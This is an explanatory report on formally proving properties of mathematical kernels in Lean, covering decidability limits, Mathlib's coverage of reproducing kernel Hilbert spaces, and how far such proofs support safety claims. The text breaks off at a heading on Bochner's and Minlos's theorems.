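# Automatic proofs about mathematical kernels: what provers can do, and what their proofs establish about safety

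## Kernels, formal proofs and safety claims

Three kinds of mathematical kernel appear in the theory of learning systems. The first is a function that scores how similar two points are, which some prediction methods use to compare new data with old data. The second is a rule that assigns a probability distribution to each input, as a language model assigns each text a distribution over possible next words. The third is the part of a map's domain that the map sends to zero. A neural-network layer that multiplies its input by a matrix gives the same output for any two inputs whose difference lies in the matrix's kernel.

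Guarantees about such a system, for instance that its error stays below some limit, often rely on a theorem about a kernel. Can a machine prove that theorem, and if so, how much of the guarantee does the proof establish?

This report does not cover operating-system or GPU kernels. Here, "proof checker" means the part of a proof assistant that its developers call a "kernel."

### The mathematical objects

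A symmetric function k(x, y) is a positive definite kernel if, for any finite set of points x₁, …, xₙ and any real weights c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs (i, j), including i = j, is not negative. Cuturi (2009) uses this definition for the whole field of kernel methods in *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning*.

The usual example is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)). It equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and σ controls how fast it falls. With σ = 1 and the points 0 and 1 on a line, k(0, 1) is about 0.61. The total is then about c₁² + c₂² + 1.21c₁c₂, which is never negative for any weights c₁ and c₂.

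A cruder similarity score is not positive definite. Let k(x, y) be 1 when two numbers lie within distance 1 of each other and 0 otherwise, and take the points 0, 1 and 2 with weights 1, −1 and 1. The points paired with themselves contribute 3 and the neighbouring pairs contribute −4, so the total is −1. One such example is enough to refute a claim of positive definiteness, but checking individual sets of points can't establish it, because a proof has to cover every finite set. For some families of kernels, a fixed procedure can supply such a proof.

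Each positive definite kernel also determines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The space contains every weighted sum f(x) = c₁k(x₁, x) + … + cₙk(xₙ, x), together with the limits of such sums. Its norm assigns each function a number that measures how rough the function is relative to the kernel. The squared norm of the weighted sum f equals the total from the test, which shows why that total must not be negative. For the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, the function k(0, x) − k(1, x) has squared norm 2 − 1.21, or about 0.79.

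A Markov kernel is a rule that assigns a probability distribution on outputs to each input. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, illustrates it with weather. After a good day, the next day is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. After a bad day, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The kernel assigns the first distribution to "good" and the second to "bad". The definition also requires that, for every measurable set of outputs, the probability of landing in it is a measurable function of the input, so that one can average the rule over a random input. This condition holds automatically for finitely many inputs, as with the weather, but may not hold when the inputs form a continuum.

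Even this small kernel has properties that call for a proof. Suppose today is good, and let p be the chance that a given later day is bad. The chance that the day after it is bad is 0.2(1 − p) + 0.6p = 0.2 + 0.4p. Starting from p = 0, the chances run 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and so on. They never pass one third, because if p is at most 1/3, then 0.2 + 0.4p is also at most 1/3. This induction covers every future day, while a simulation of any length covers only the days it reaches.

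The third meaning comes from algebra. The map from the integers to the integers modulo 2 sends each even number to 0 and each odd number to 1, so its kernel, the set of integers sent to 0, is the set of even integers. Category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps (or morphisms) between them, defines kernels without mentioning elements. nLab's *kernel*, an entry in a wiki on category theory, in effect defines the kernel of a morphism f from A to B as an object K with a map into A such that applying that map and then f gives zero, and every other map into A with the same property passes through K in exactly one way. For example, multiplication by 6 sends every integer to one that becomes 0 modulo 2. It therefore passes through the even numbers, first sending m to the even number 6m and then treating 6m as an integer.

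The word "kernel" has still other uses in mathematics. Cuturi notes that the Epanechnikov kernel, a standard tool for estimating probability densities, is not positive definite. Readers therefore need to know which definition of "kernel" a theorem uses before they can interpret it.

### What a formal proof consists of

A formal proof includes every step, whereas a proof in a journal leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one whose every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that the checking is best done by computer. People or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in an exact language, and software called a proof assistant checks them.

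Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians; others include Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Much of Lean's appeal comes from its main library, Mathlib, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. Hales puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code. Anyone can cite these results instead of proving them again. Human experts review additions to Mathlib, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, treats the library as trustworthy for that reason. AI-generated libraries now exist too, but they do not automatically deserve the same trust.

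Here is a theorem in Lean about the third kind of kernel. It assumes that the file has already imported Mathlib.

```
theorem kernel_of_reduction (n : ℕ) :
    (Int.castAddHom (ZMod n)).ker = AddSubgroup.zmultiples (n : ℤ) :=
  ZMod.ker_intCastAddHom n
```

In words, the theorem kernel_of_reduction is that for every natural number n, the kernel of the map from the integers to the integers modulo n equals the set of integer multiples of n. The proof applies the Mathlib theorem ZMod.ker_intCastAddHom to n. When n = 2, the kernel is the set of even integers.

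Everything between the name and the sign := is the formal statement. Its meaning depends on the definitions of ZMod n, .ker and multiples, which are stored elsewhere. Some definitions differ slightly from what a reader might assume. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the theorem also covers n = 0. In that case, "the integers modulo 0" are the integers themselves, and the kernel contains only 0. In probability theory, as Degenne explains, a Mathlib kernel is a function into measures together with a proof that the function is measurable, and those measures need not have total mass 1. A user who wants a Markov kernel has to add that requirement.

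The last line is the proof, and it is short only because Mathlib already contains the results it needs. LeanSearch, a search engine for Mathlib, displays the original proof, which uses two tactics, commands that build part of a formal proof automatically. The first, "ext", reduces the equality of two sets of integers to showing that an arbitrary integer belongs to the first set exactly when it belongs to the second. The second, "rw", rewrites both sides of that statement. Belonging to the multiples of n becomes "n divides the integer", and belonging to the kernel becomes "the map sends the integer to zero". An earlier theorem turns the latter into "n divides the integer" too, so the two sides match and the proof is complete.

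Every proof rests on axioms, which the system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones: two statements that imply each other are equal; one can choose an element from any non-empty collection; and when one groups objects under a relation, related objects belong to the same group. Users can add more axioms, including false ones, and a theorem that depends on an added axiom is only as trustworthy as that axiom.

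The proof checker is the small program that reads the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book about this program, describes it as the minimum machinery that can construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. It is kept small because people rely on it, rather than on the tools that produced the proof, to establish validity. A tactic may contain errors, and an AI system may produce nonsense, but a proof that the checker correctly accepts is still valid.

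Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, the word "sorry". If it replaced the last line of the theorem above, Lean would give a warning but still let later theorems use the result. This is useful during a long project but misleading once the work is supposed to be finished. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor can show its sign of success beside a theorem even when an earlier result that it uses still contains the placeholder. To check for this, users can run the command "#print axioms", which lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the theorem depends on. If any proof it relies on contains "sorry", the list includes an extra axiom called sorryAx.

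Writing down a statement is also different from proving it. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who announce formal proofs, points out that a Lean user can define the statement 2 + 2 = 5 and give it a name. The file compiles because the statement is well-formed, even though it is false. But the user cannot prove it without a false axiom, a placeholder or a fault in the checker.

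### Four links between a proof and a safety claim

A safety claim states that a real system will stay within some limit on harm, under stated conditions. For example, suppose a solar-powered pump drains a mine and stands idle on bad-weather days. Its operator claims that, after a good day, the chance that the pump is idle on any particular later day is at most one in three. The induction on the weather kernel supports this claim only through four links, and the claim fails if any one of them fails.

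The formal statement, with all the definitions it depends on, must have the meaning required for the safety claim. If the statement left out the condition that today is good, the bound would be false, because the chance of a bad day after another bad day is 0.6. A theorem that the long-run share of bad days is one third would be true and easy to prove, but it would not cover each particular day, as the operator promised. Both errors would be in the statement rather than the proof. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended.

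A person or program then has to produce a complete formal proof of that statement, with no placeholders and no added axioms. For the pump, this proof is a few lines long. Large proofs used to be feasible only for the most patient teams. Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, at about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that the company's model Claude had written a complete formal proof of that theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof ran to 13 million lines of Lean and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had had a proof on paper since the 1990s, so this was more translation than discovery. Smaller formalizations are becoming routine too. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to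 a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

The check must be sound, meaning that the proof checker accepts a proof only if it establishes the statement. This requirement fails if the checker has a soundness bug, which lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Lean has had at least one such bug. The check can also fail for more ordinary reasons. For instance, the build process may never compile the file that contains the main theorem, so the proof goes unchecked.

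The assumptions must hold of the real system. The theorem about the pump assumes the numbers 0.8 and 0.4, which Degenne introduces with the word "suppose". The operator needs evidence that these numbers fit the weather at the mine and that tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. The operator also needs the pump to run whenever the weather is good, which depends on parts such as bearings and fuses that the theorem does not cover.

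Proofs about the other kinds of kernel also depend on assumptions. Cuturi writes that people choose a positive definite kernel for a prediction task in the "hope" that its RKHS contains useful functions with low norm, and error bounds built on kernels commonly assume a limit on the norm of the true function. A theorem about the kernel of a matrix concerns exact arithmetic, but a device that multiplies by the matrix rounds its numbers, so an input in the kernel may produce an output slightly different from zero. Deciding whether such gaps are small enough to ignore requires measurements of the device and the world around it, which a proof assistant cannot access.

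## Which kernel properties a fixed procedure can settle

A program can answer some questions about kernels by following a fixed procedure that always stops with the right answer. For others it has to search for a proof, and the search may never end. A family of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm answers all of them correctly in finite time, and undecidable otherwise. These terms apply only to families because, as Poonen (2012) points out in *Undecidable problems*, any single question is answered correctly by either an algorithm that prints "yes" or one that prints "no", even if nobody knows which.

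### Closure rules and the Gaussian kernel

Mathematicians often prove that a kernel is positive definite by building it from simpler kernels, using rules that preserve the property. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) lists such rules for sums, limits and products. Below, the "total" of a kernel is the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) from the definition.

- For any real-valued function f, the kernel f(x)f(y) is positive definite, because its total is the square of c₁f(x₁) + … + cₙf(xₙ).
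- If k₁ and k₂ are positive definite and the numbers a and b are not negative, then ak₁ + bk₂ is positive definite. Its total is a times the total of k₁ plus b times the total of k₂.
- If a sequence of positive definite kernels converges to k at every pair of points, then k is positive definite, because a limit of non-negative totals is not negative.
- The product k₁(x, y)k₂(x, y) of two positive definite kernels is positive definite. This is Schur's theorem.

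Only the product rule needs a nontrivial proof. A symmetric matrix A is positive semidefinite if the sum of cᵢcⱼAᵢⱼ over all i and j is nonnegative for every vector c. The values of k₂ on a finite set of points form such a matrix, and by linear algebra any such matrix is a sum of matrices with entries vᵢvⱼ. Replacing k₂ with this decomposition turns the sum for k₁k₂ into several sums for k₁ alone, one for each v, with weights cᵢvᵢ instead of cᵢ. Each of these sums is nonnegative, so their total is too.

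The Gaussian kernel follows in four steps.

1. The dot product x·y is positive definite, because its total is the squared length of the vector c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ.
2. By the product and sum rules, so is (x·y)ʲ/(j! σ²ʲ) for every whole number j ≥ 1. For j = 0 the expression is the constant 1, which is f(x)f(y) with f = 1.
3. Adding these terms for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the power series of exp(x·y/σ²). Each partial sum is positive definite, so the limit is too.
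4. Multiply by f(x)f(y) with f(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/(2σ²)). The exponents add up to −(‖x‖² − 2x·y + ‖y‖²)/(2σ²), which equals −‖x − y‖²/(2σ²).

A program can check each step mechanically, but finding the steps is another matter. Nothing in the formula exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)) announces that one should split it into three factors, and a program that fails to find a derivation has not shown that the kernel is bad. (Bochner's theorem offers a different route for continuous kernels that depend only on x − y.)

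The rules do give a complete test for one family of kernels, the functions ψ(x·y) of the dot product. Hofmann and colleagues report that such a kernel is positive definite in spaces of every dimension exactly when ψ has a power series that converges everywhere and has no negative coefficient. The exponential function meets this condition, but the hyperbolic tangent, which some practitioners have used as a "sigmoid kernel", does not, because its series begins t − t³/3.

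### Polynomial kernels

Polynomial kernels on real space have a procedure that always gives an answer. Let m(x) be the vector of all monomials up to some degree. For one real variable and degree 2, m(x) = (1, x, x²). Any symmetric polynomial of that degree in x and in y has the form

k(x, y) = m(x)ᵀ A m(y),

where A is a symmetric matrix of coefficients. The entry of A in the row for x and the column for x², for instance, is the coefficient of xy². The polynomial therefore determines A, and k is positive definite exactly when A is positive semidefinite.

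One direction, that k is positive semidefinite if A is, has a short proof. For points xᵢ and weights cᵢ, let v be the vector c₁m(x₁) + … + cₙm(xₙ). The sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j equals vᵀAv, which can't be negative if A is positive semidefinite.

For the other direction, suppose the total is never negative. Then vᵀAv ≥ 0 for every v that is a weighted sum of vectors m(xᵢ), and it remains to show that every v is such a sum. If some v were not, the vectors m(x) would all lie in a smaller subspace, and some non-zero vector w would be orthogonal to all of them. Then w·m(x), a polynomial whose coefficients are the entries of w, would be zero at every real point without being the zero polynomial, which is impossible.

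The kernel (1 + xy)² = 1 + 2xy + x²y² has a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 2 and 1, so it is positive definite. The kernel k(x, y) = 1 − xy + x²y² has diagonal entries 1, −1 and 1, so it is not. The proof also shows that any points and weights that make v = (0, 1, 0) will expose the failure. The points 1 and −1 with weights 1/2 and −1/2 do this. Since k(1, 1) = k(−1, −1) = 1 and k(1, −1) = 3, the total is 1/4 + 1/4 − 3/2 = −1.

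The signs of a kernel's coefficients are generally a poor guide to whether it is positive definite. The kernel 1 − x − y + xy has two negative coefficients but is positive definite because it equals (1 − x)(1 − y). The kernel 1 + 2x + 2y + xy has only positive coefficients but is not positive definite, since its quadratic form equals −3 at the points 0 and 1 with weights −3 and 1.

When the coefficients are fractions, a program can test A by exact elimination, much as one solves linear equations. It starts with the first diagonal entry. A fails if that entry is negative, or if it is zero and another entry in its row is not. If the whole row is zero, the program drops it. If the diagonal entry is positive, the program subtracts a term of the form f(x)f(y) with a positive factor and continues with a smaller matrix. For 1 + x + y + 2xy, it subtracts (1 + x)(1 + y) and is left with xy, which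 completes the proof. For 1 + 2x + 2y + xy, it subtracts (1 + 2x)(1 + 2y) and is left with −3xy, which yields the refutation above. A proof assistant can check either result by expanding brackets and adding fractions.

The criterion depends on the domain. On the real line, 2xy − x²y² is not positive definite, since k(2, 2) = 8 − 16 = −8. If x and y can only be 0 or 1, then x² = x and y² = y, so the kernel reduces to xy, which is positive definite. The matrix A is the same in both cases, so a formal statement with the wrong domain can turn a false claim into a true one.

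### Why finite tests can refute but not prove

If a program can compute a continuous kernel's values to any accuracy, and the kernel is not positive definite, the program can find points and weights that prove this. It searches all finite lists of rational points and weights, computing each total more and more accurately, and stops when one is certainly negative. If the kernel is positive definite, the program runs forever. Rational points and weights are enough because the kernel is continuous, so small changes to them change the total only slightly.

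It is also hard to know how many points to try. *An Operator Theoretical Approach to Mercer's Theorem* (Gheondea, 2025) proves that every positive definite kernel satisfies k(x, y)² ≤ k(x, x)k(y, y), which follows from the definition with just two points. The earlier kernel that equals 1 when |x − y| ≤ 1 and 0 otherwise also satisfies this inequality. It passes every test with two points, because the total is (c₁ + c₂)² if the points are at most 1 apart and c₁² + c₂² if they are not. It fails only with a third point, as in the earlier example.

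Larger tests have the same weakness. Let k(x, y) be 1 when x = y and −0.001 otherwise. On n different points its total is 1.001 times the sum of the squared weights, minus 0.001 times the square of their sum. The square of the sum is at most n times the sum of the squares, so the total can't be negative for any n up to 1,001. With 1,002 points, all of weight 1, the total is −1.002. Someone who tested this kernel on data sets of a thousand points would never see it fail, whatever the points and weights.

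*An Empirical Approach For Probing the Definiteness of Kernels* (2018) describes the same problem in practice, where a kernel that is not positive definite may still give a positive semidefinite matrix on a particular data set. Getting such a matrix shows only that an algorithm will run on that data.

A false claim can be plausible as well as hard to refute by testing. The Gaussian kernel is positive definite on flat space for every width σ, so it seems plausible that the same holds on a curved space, such as a sphere, if ‖x − y‖ is replaced by the length of the shortest path along the surface. Feragen, Lauze and Hauberg (2014), in *Geodesic Exponential Kernels*, proved that this is false for every complete, smooth curved space. If it were true, a classical theorem of Schoenberg would give a distance-preserving map from the space into a Hilbert space. Shortest paths would become straight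 lines, so every triangle in the space would have the geometry of a flat triangle, which is not the case on a sphere.

This left open whether the kernel might work for many widths, or for the ones people use. Da Costa, Mostajeran and Ortega (2023) showed in *The Gaussian kernel on the circle and spaces that admit isometric embeddings* that no width works on the circle. No width works on a sphere either, because a sphere contains circles whose shortest paths are also shortest on the sphere.

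Checking only a few points can miss this. On a circle of radius 1, with σ = 1 and distance measured along the arc, four equally spaced points give a non-negative total for every choice of weights. Eight equally spaced points, with weights that alternate between 1 and −1, give a total of about −0.033. The proof for flat space fails here because its last step expands ‖x − y‖² into ‖x‖² − 2x·y + ‖y‖², and squared arc length has no such expansion.

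Small changes can make the kernel positive definite. If distance is measured in a straight line through the interior of the circle, the points are treated as ordinary points of the plane and the original proof applies. Feragen and colleagues also show that the Laplacian kernel, which uses exp(−λd) instead of exp(−λd²) for a distance d, is positive definite on spheres for every positive λ.

### Real arithmetic and sums of squares

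Alfred Tarski found a much broader procedure, which decides any statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "for every real number" and "there is a real number". The method, called real quantifier elimination, removes the "for every" and "there is" phrases one at a time until only comparisons between specific numbers remain. For example, "there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² ≥ 4c. The computation required can rise very steeply with the number of variables.

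For a fixed number of points, the procedure can settle the test for any kernel defined by polynomials and polynomial inequalities. For the kernel with the cut-off at distance 1, the two-point test is a single statement about four real numbers (two points and two weights). The procedure proves that the kernel passes this test but fails the three-point test. Positive definiteness, however, requires the kernel to pass the test for every number of points, and an infinite list of statements may not be decidable as a whole even if each one is.

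Debus and Schabert (2026), in *Hilbert's 17th problem for symmetric functions*, give an example of this jump. They study formulas built from the power sums x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + …, where one formula defines a polynomial for every number of variables. Tarski's procedure decides whether the polynomial is ever negative for any given number of variables, but they prove that no algorithm decides this for all numbers of variables at once. Their proof represents a list of whole numbers by how many coordinates take each of several fixed values. This turns questions about whole-number solutions of equations into questions about whether these polynomials are ever negative.

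Their theorem is not about positive definite kernels, and it does not contradict the procedure for polynomial kernels. A single matrix can settle every case for a polynomial kernel because the kernel's total depends on the points and weights only through the vector v, which has the same number of entries however many points there are.

An algorithm's "yes" may also be hard for others to check. A sum-of-squares certificate avoids this problem by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares, which is never negative. On the diagonal, where y = x, the failed kernel 1 − xy + x²y² becomes 1 − x² + x⁴, which equals (1 − x²)² + x². This identity certifies that the kernel passes every one-point test.

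Finding such certificates takes more work than testing a kernel. In the kernel, x·y and 1·y² are different terms, so there is only one matrix A to test. In a polynomial in x alone, x·x and 1·x² are the same term, so many matrices represent the same polynomial and a program has to look for a positive semidefinite one among them. Sometimes none exists. Motzkin's polynomial M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, but it is not a sum of squares of polynomials. Artin proved that a certificate still exists in every such case, if one first multiplies by a suitable sum of squares. For M, the multiplier 1 + x² + y² is enough:

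```
(1 + x² + y²) · M(x, y) =
    (x²y − y)² + (xy² − x)² + (x²y² − 1)²
    + 1/4 · (xy³ − x³y)² + 3/4 · (xy³ + x³y − 2xy)²
```

Checking this identity takes only school algebra, but finding it is harder, so an untrusted program can do the search and a proof checker can verify the result. Artin's guarantee holds for each fixed number of variables. Debus and Schabert give a formula of degree 8, defined for any number of variables and positive at every non-zero point, for which no single multiplier formula works for every number of variables.

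### Where no procedure can exist

No algorithm can decide, for every kernel of a certain simple form, whether it is positive definite. Choose a function f on the real line, and let k(x, y) equal f(x) when x = y and 0 otherwise. For different points x₁, …, xₙ with weights c₁, …, cₙ, the total is c₁²f(x₁) + … + cₙ²f(xₙ). If f is never negative, neither is the total. If f is negative at some point, that point alone with weight 1 gives a negative total. So k is positive definite exactly when f is never negative, and a procedure that could decide positive definiteness for all kernels of this form could also decide whether any such f is ever negative.

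The jump in this kernel is not essential. The kernel min(f(x), f(y)) is continuous whenever f is, and it is also positive definite exactly when f is never negative. A point where f is negative refutes positive definiteness, as before. If f is never negative, min(f(x), f(y)) is the length of the overlap between the intervals from 0 to f(x) and from 0 to f(y). If S(u) is the sum of the weights of the points whose intervals reach height u, then the weighted total of the kernel is the integral of S(u)², so it is not negative.

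How hard it is to settle the sign of f depends on which functions its formula may contain. If f is a polynomial with rational coefficients, Tarski's procedure settles it. If f also contains the exponential function, an algorithm by Macintyre and Wilkie works provided Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. If the formula may contain the sine function, no algorithm can settle the sign of every such f. Daniel Richardson proved the first result of this kind in 1968, and later work simplified it. In the version Poonen gives, f contains only whole numbers, x, addition, multiplication and sine.

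The proof uses sine to pick out whole numbers, since sin(πx) is zero only when x is one. Let p be a polynomial in several variables with whole-number coefficients, and consider the function

−2 + 4p(x)² + G(x)(sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₙ)),

where G is a positive polynomial that grows very fast. At a whole-number solution of p = 0, the function equals −2. If there is no such solution, it stays above 1: near whole-number points the term 4p² is large enough, and elsewhere the sine terms are. An algorithm that decided whether this function is ever negative would therefore decide whether p = 0 has a solution in whole numbers. Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no algorithm can do that. A further substitution packs all the variables into one.

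According to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025), a history of computer algebra, Richardson's theorem was a little controversial at the time because he allowed the absolute value in formulas. The absolute value matters for his result on whether a formula is always zero, but not for his result on whether a formula is ever negative.

The theorem implies that some kernels are positive definite but no prover, including an AI system, can prove it from Lean's axioms, assuming those axioms prove only true statements of this kind. If f is negative somewhere, a sufficiently accurate calculation at a rational point proves it. If Lean's axioms also allowed a proof whenever f is never negative, a program could list all possible proofs until it found one or the other. It could then decide every case, which is impossible. However, the functions in this argument encode arbitrary equations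 and look nothing like the similarity scores that people use for prediction, so the result is a limit on general-purpose procedures more than a reason to expect difficulty with any given kernel.

### Finite Markov kernels

A Markov kernel on finitely many states, with rational probabilities, is a table of fractions, and exact arithmetic settles many questions about it. To check that a table is a Markov kernel, a program confirms that no entry is negative and that the entries for each input add up to 1. With a continuum of states, a program needs a finite description of the kernel before it can calculate anything.

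A stationary distribution is one that the kernel leaves unchanged. For the weather kernel, let g be the probability of a good day and b that of a bad day. Then

g = (4/5)g + (2/5)b and g + b = 1.

The first equation gives g = 2b, so g = 2/3 and b = 1/3. The expected wait T from a good day to the next bad one also comes from a linear equation. One day always passes, and with probability 4/5 the wait starts again, so T = 1 + (4/5)T and T = 5.

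*Skolem and Positivity Completeness of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Vahanwala, 2023) considers a question that sounds just as simple but has been open for decades, namely whether the probability of being in a given state ever crosses a given threshold. The pump operator's limit of one third raises a question of this kind, and with two states a formula settles it: the chance of a bad day n days after a good one is (1 − 0.4ⁿ)/3. With more states, the probability can swing above and below its long-run value in a complicated pattern as it converges.

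Vahanwala shows that the general question is as hard as the Positivity Problem, which asks whether a sequence ever becomes negative when each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous k terms. This holds even for ergodic kernels, which settle to a single stationary distribution from any starting point. A procedure for ergodic kernels with k + 1 states would solve the Positivity Problem for sequences that look back k terms. A procedure for the Positivity Problem is known for k up to 5. A procedure for ergodic kernels with seven states, such as seven kinds of weather, would solve it for k = 6. Vahanwala explains that this would reveal facts that were out of reach of number theory in 2023, about how well fractions approximate given irrational numbers.

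No one has shown that the problem is undecidable either. *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, July 2026) still describes it as open, along with the related Skolem Problem of whether such a sequence ever reaches zero.

The hard case is a threshold that exactly equals the long-run probability. For an ergodic kernel, a program can compute a day after which the probability stays within any chosen distance of its long-run value. If the threshold differs from that value, only finitely many days remain to check. For a seven-state weather model with a long-run chance of one third, a program could always settle a claimed limit of 34 percent, but no known procedure is sure to settle a limit of exactly one third.

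### Kernels of morphisms and equality of morphisms

Elimination also finds the algebraic kernel of a matrix of fractions, which is the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero. For example, the kernel of the map that takes (x, y) to x + 2y is the set of all multiples of (2, −1).

For groups, the corresponding question can be undecidable. Suppose a group is described by a finite list of generators and a finite list of equations between their products. The map from this group to the one-element group sends everything to the identity, so its kernel is the whole group. The kernel is therefore trivial exactly when the group has only one element. Adian and Rabin proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can decide this for every such description.

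A similar obstacle arises in deciding whether two morphisms are equal. A finitely presented category is specified by finitely many objects, finitely many basic morphisms between them, and finitely many equations between composites. Two composites are equal exactly when applying the equations step by step can turn the first into the second. Sometimes this is easy to check. For example, if there is one object, two basic morphisms a and b, and the single equation ab = ba, a program can sort the letters of both composites and compare the results.

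A category with one object is a monoid, a set with an associative product and an identity. Post and Markov proved in 1947 that for some finitely presented semigroups, which are like monoids but need not have an identity, no algorithm decides whether two products are equal. This remains true when an identity is added, so equality of morphisms in a finitely presented category is undecidable in general. If two morphisms are equal, a systematic search will eventually find a chain of rewriting steps that proves it, but if they differ, the search may go on forever. For positive definite kernels, the easy direction is the opposite one.

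One important class of equations is an exception. A monoidal category has an operation ⊗ that combines objects, such as the tensor product of vector spaces. The objects (A ⊗ B) ⊗ C and A ⊗ (B ⊗ C) need not be identical, but a specified reversible morphism connects them, and other such morphisms add or remove a unit object. With four objects, there are two routes from ((A ⊗ B) ⊗ C) ⊗ D to A ⊗ (B ⊗ (C ⊗ D)), one in two steps and one in three, and the axioms require them to give the same morphism. By Mac Lane's coherence theorem, any two morphisms built only from these structural ones are equal if they have the same formal starting and ending expressions.

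A program can therefore settle such an equation without search by checking that both composites use only structural morphisms and that they have the same starting expression and the same ending expression. The theorem does not extend to other morphisms. If users add their own basic morphisms and equations, equality can again become undecidable.

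## What formal libraries already contain about kernels

A prover can cite only definitions and theorems already written in the proof assistant's language, and it has to build anything else it needs. The undecidability results seldom matter for a particular kernel in use, but when the library lacks a result, the prover may have to write thousands of lines to establish what it could otherwise have cited in one.

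In *Formalization of QFT*, which describes a Lean project in quantum field theory, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) estimate that formalizing one page of a textbook used to take around a week. They put Mathlib's growth at about 300,000 lines a year, or one textbook every two months from several hundred contributors. Writing is now much faster. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which would have taken Mathlib more than 40 years to add at that rate. But Mathlib accepts only readable code that follows its community's conventions, and this review was still slow in early 2026, so a finished proof may stay in a separate library for a long time.

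Coverage also affects which version of a theorem people try to prove. Physicists have several rigorous definitions of a quantum field theory, and Douglas and colleagues chose one based on probability measures because Mathlib covers probability fairly well. It had too little of the theory of operators on Hilbert spaces for some of the alternatives. Mathlib still lacked three theorems they needed, so they assumed all three as axioms in their first release. In later releases, they proved or avoided them.

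### Positive definite kernels in Mathlib

Mathlib's *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* starts from the function space and derives the kernel. It defines an RKHS as a space H of functions on a set X, with an inner product, in which evaluation at each point is continuous, so functions that are close in the norm of H also have close values at any given point. In the file's description, H is a Hilbert space, which means that it is complete: every Cauchy sequence (one whose terms get arbitrarily close to each other) has a limit in H. The formal definition omits completeness, and the theorems that need it add it as a hypothesis.

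The functions may take values in a second Hilbert space V, which suits a predictor with several outputs. The kernel's value k(x, y) is then a linear map from V to V. If V is the real line, such a map multiplies by a number, so k is an ordinary kernel.

For real-valued functions, the derivation starts from the fact that every continuous linear map from a Hilbert space to the real numbers is an inner product with some fixed element. So for each point x there is a function kₓ in H with f(x) = ⟨f, kₓ⟩ for every f in H, which is the "reproducing" property. The kernel is then defined by k(x, y) = ⟨kₓ, k_y⟩. It is positive definite because its total is, as before, the squared norm of a weighted sum, here c₁kₓ₁ + … + cₙkₓₙ. The file proves this for general V, and also proves that such weighted sums come arbitrarily close to every function in H.

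In the opposite direction, the Moore–Aronszajn theorem states that every positive definite kernel has exactly one RKHS, as given in LORIA's *Reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS)*. Mathlib contains the existence half of this theorem. Its definition OfKernel builds an RKHS from any positive semidefinite K, and its theorem kernel_ofKernel proves that the kernel of this space is K.

In this construction, different lists of weights can describe the same function. For the kernel xy, weight 1 at the point 2 and weight −2 at the point 1 give 2y − 2y, which is zero although the weights are not. Mathlib therefore starts with a "pre-inner product", which allows non-zero elements of length zero, and constructs a true Hilbert space afterwards.

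The file has no theorem for the uniqueness half, although the proof on paper is short. If two spaces have the same kernel, both contain the functions kₓ, with the same inner products between them. Matching each weighted sum of these functions in one space with the same sum in the other therefore preserves norms. Every function in each space is a limit of such sums, so the matching extends to the whole of both spaces, and because evaluation is continuous, matched elements are the same function. The file already contains most of the facts this proof uses. In Lean, the two spaces are different types and can't be stated to be equal, so the theorem has to be stated as the existence of a norm-preserving linear map from one onto the other that leaves every function value unchanged. Anyone who proves an error bound that depends on "the" RKHS norm of a function needs this theorem, since otherwise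 the bound might depend on how the space was built.

Mercer's theorem is also absent from the file. For a continuous positive definite kernel on a closed interval, it gives an expansion

k(x, y) = λ₁e₁(x)e₁(y) + λ₂e₂(x)e₂(y) + …,

in which no λᵢ is negative, the sum converges uniformly, and the functions eᵢ are orthonormal with respect to integration over the interval. Gheondea approaches the theorem partly through a simpler fact about RKHSs: if e₁, e₂, … is an orthonormal basis of the RKHS itself, then k(x, y) is the sum of the products eᵢ(x)eᵢ(y). For the kernel (1 + xy)², the functions 1, √2·x and x² form such a basis, and the products add up to 1 + 2xy + x²y².

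This basis does not give Mercer's expansion, because 1 and x² are not orthogonal with respect to integration. The integral of their product, x², is positive. To find functions that are orthogonal in both senses, one studies the operator that sends f to the integral of k(x, y)f(y) over y. Douglas and colleagues found that Mathlib has little on this part of analysis. The to-do notes beside the definitions in the RKHS file concern only housekeeping, such as hiding an auxiliary space from users.

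### Bochner's and Minlos's theorems

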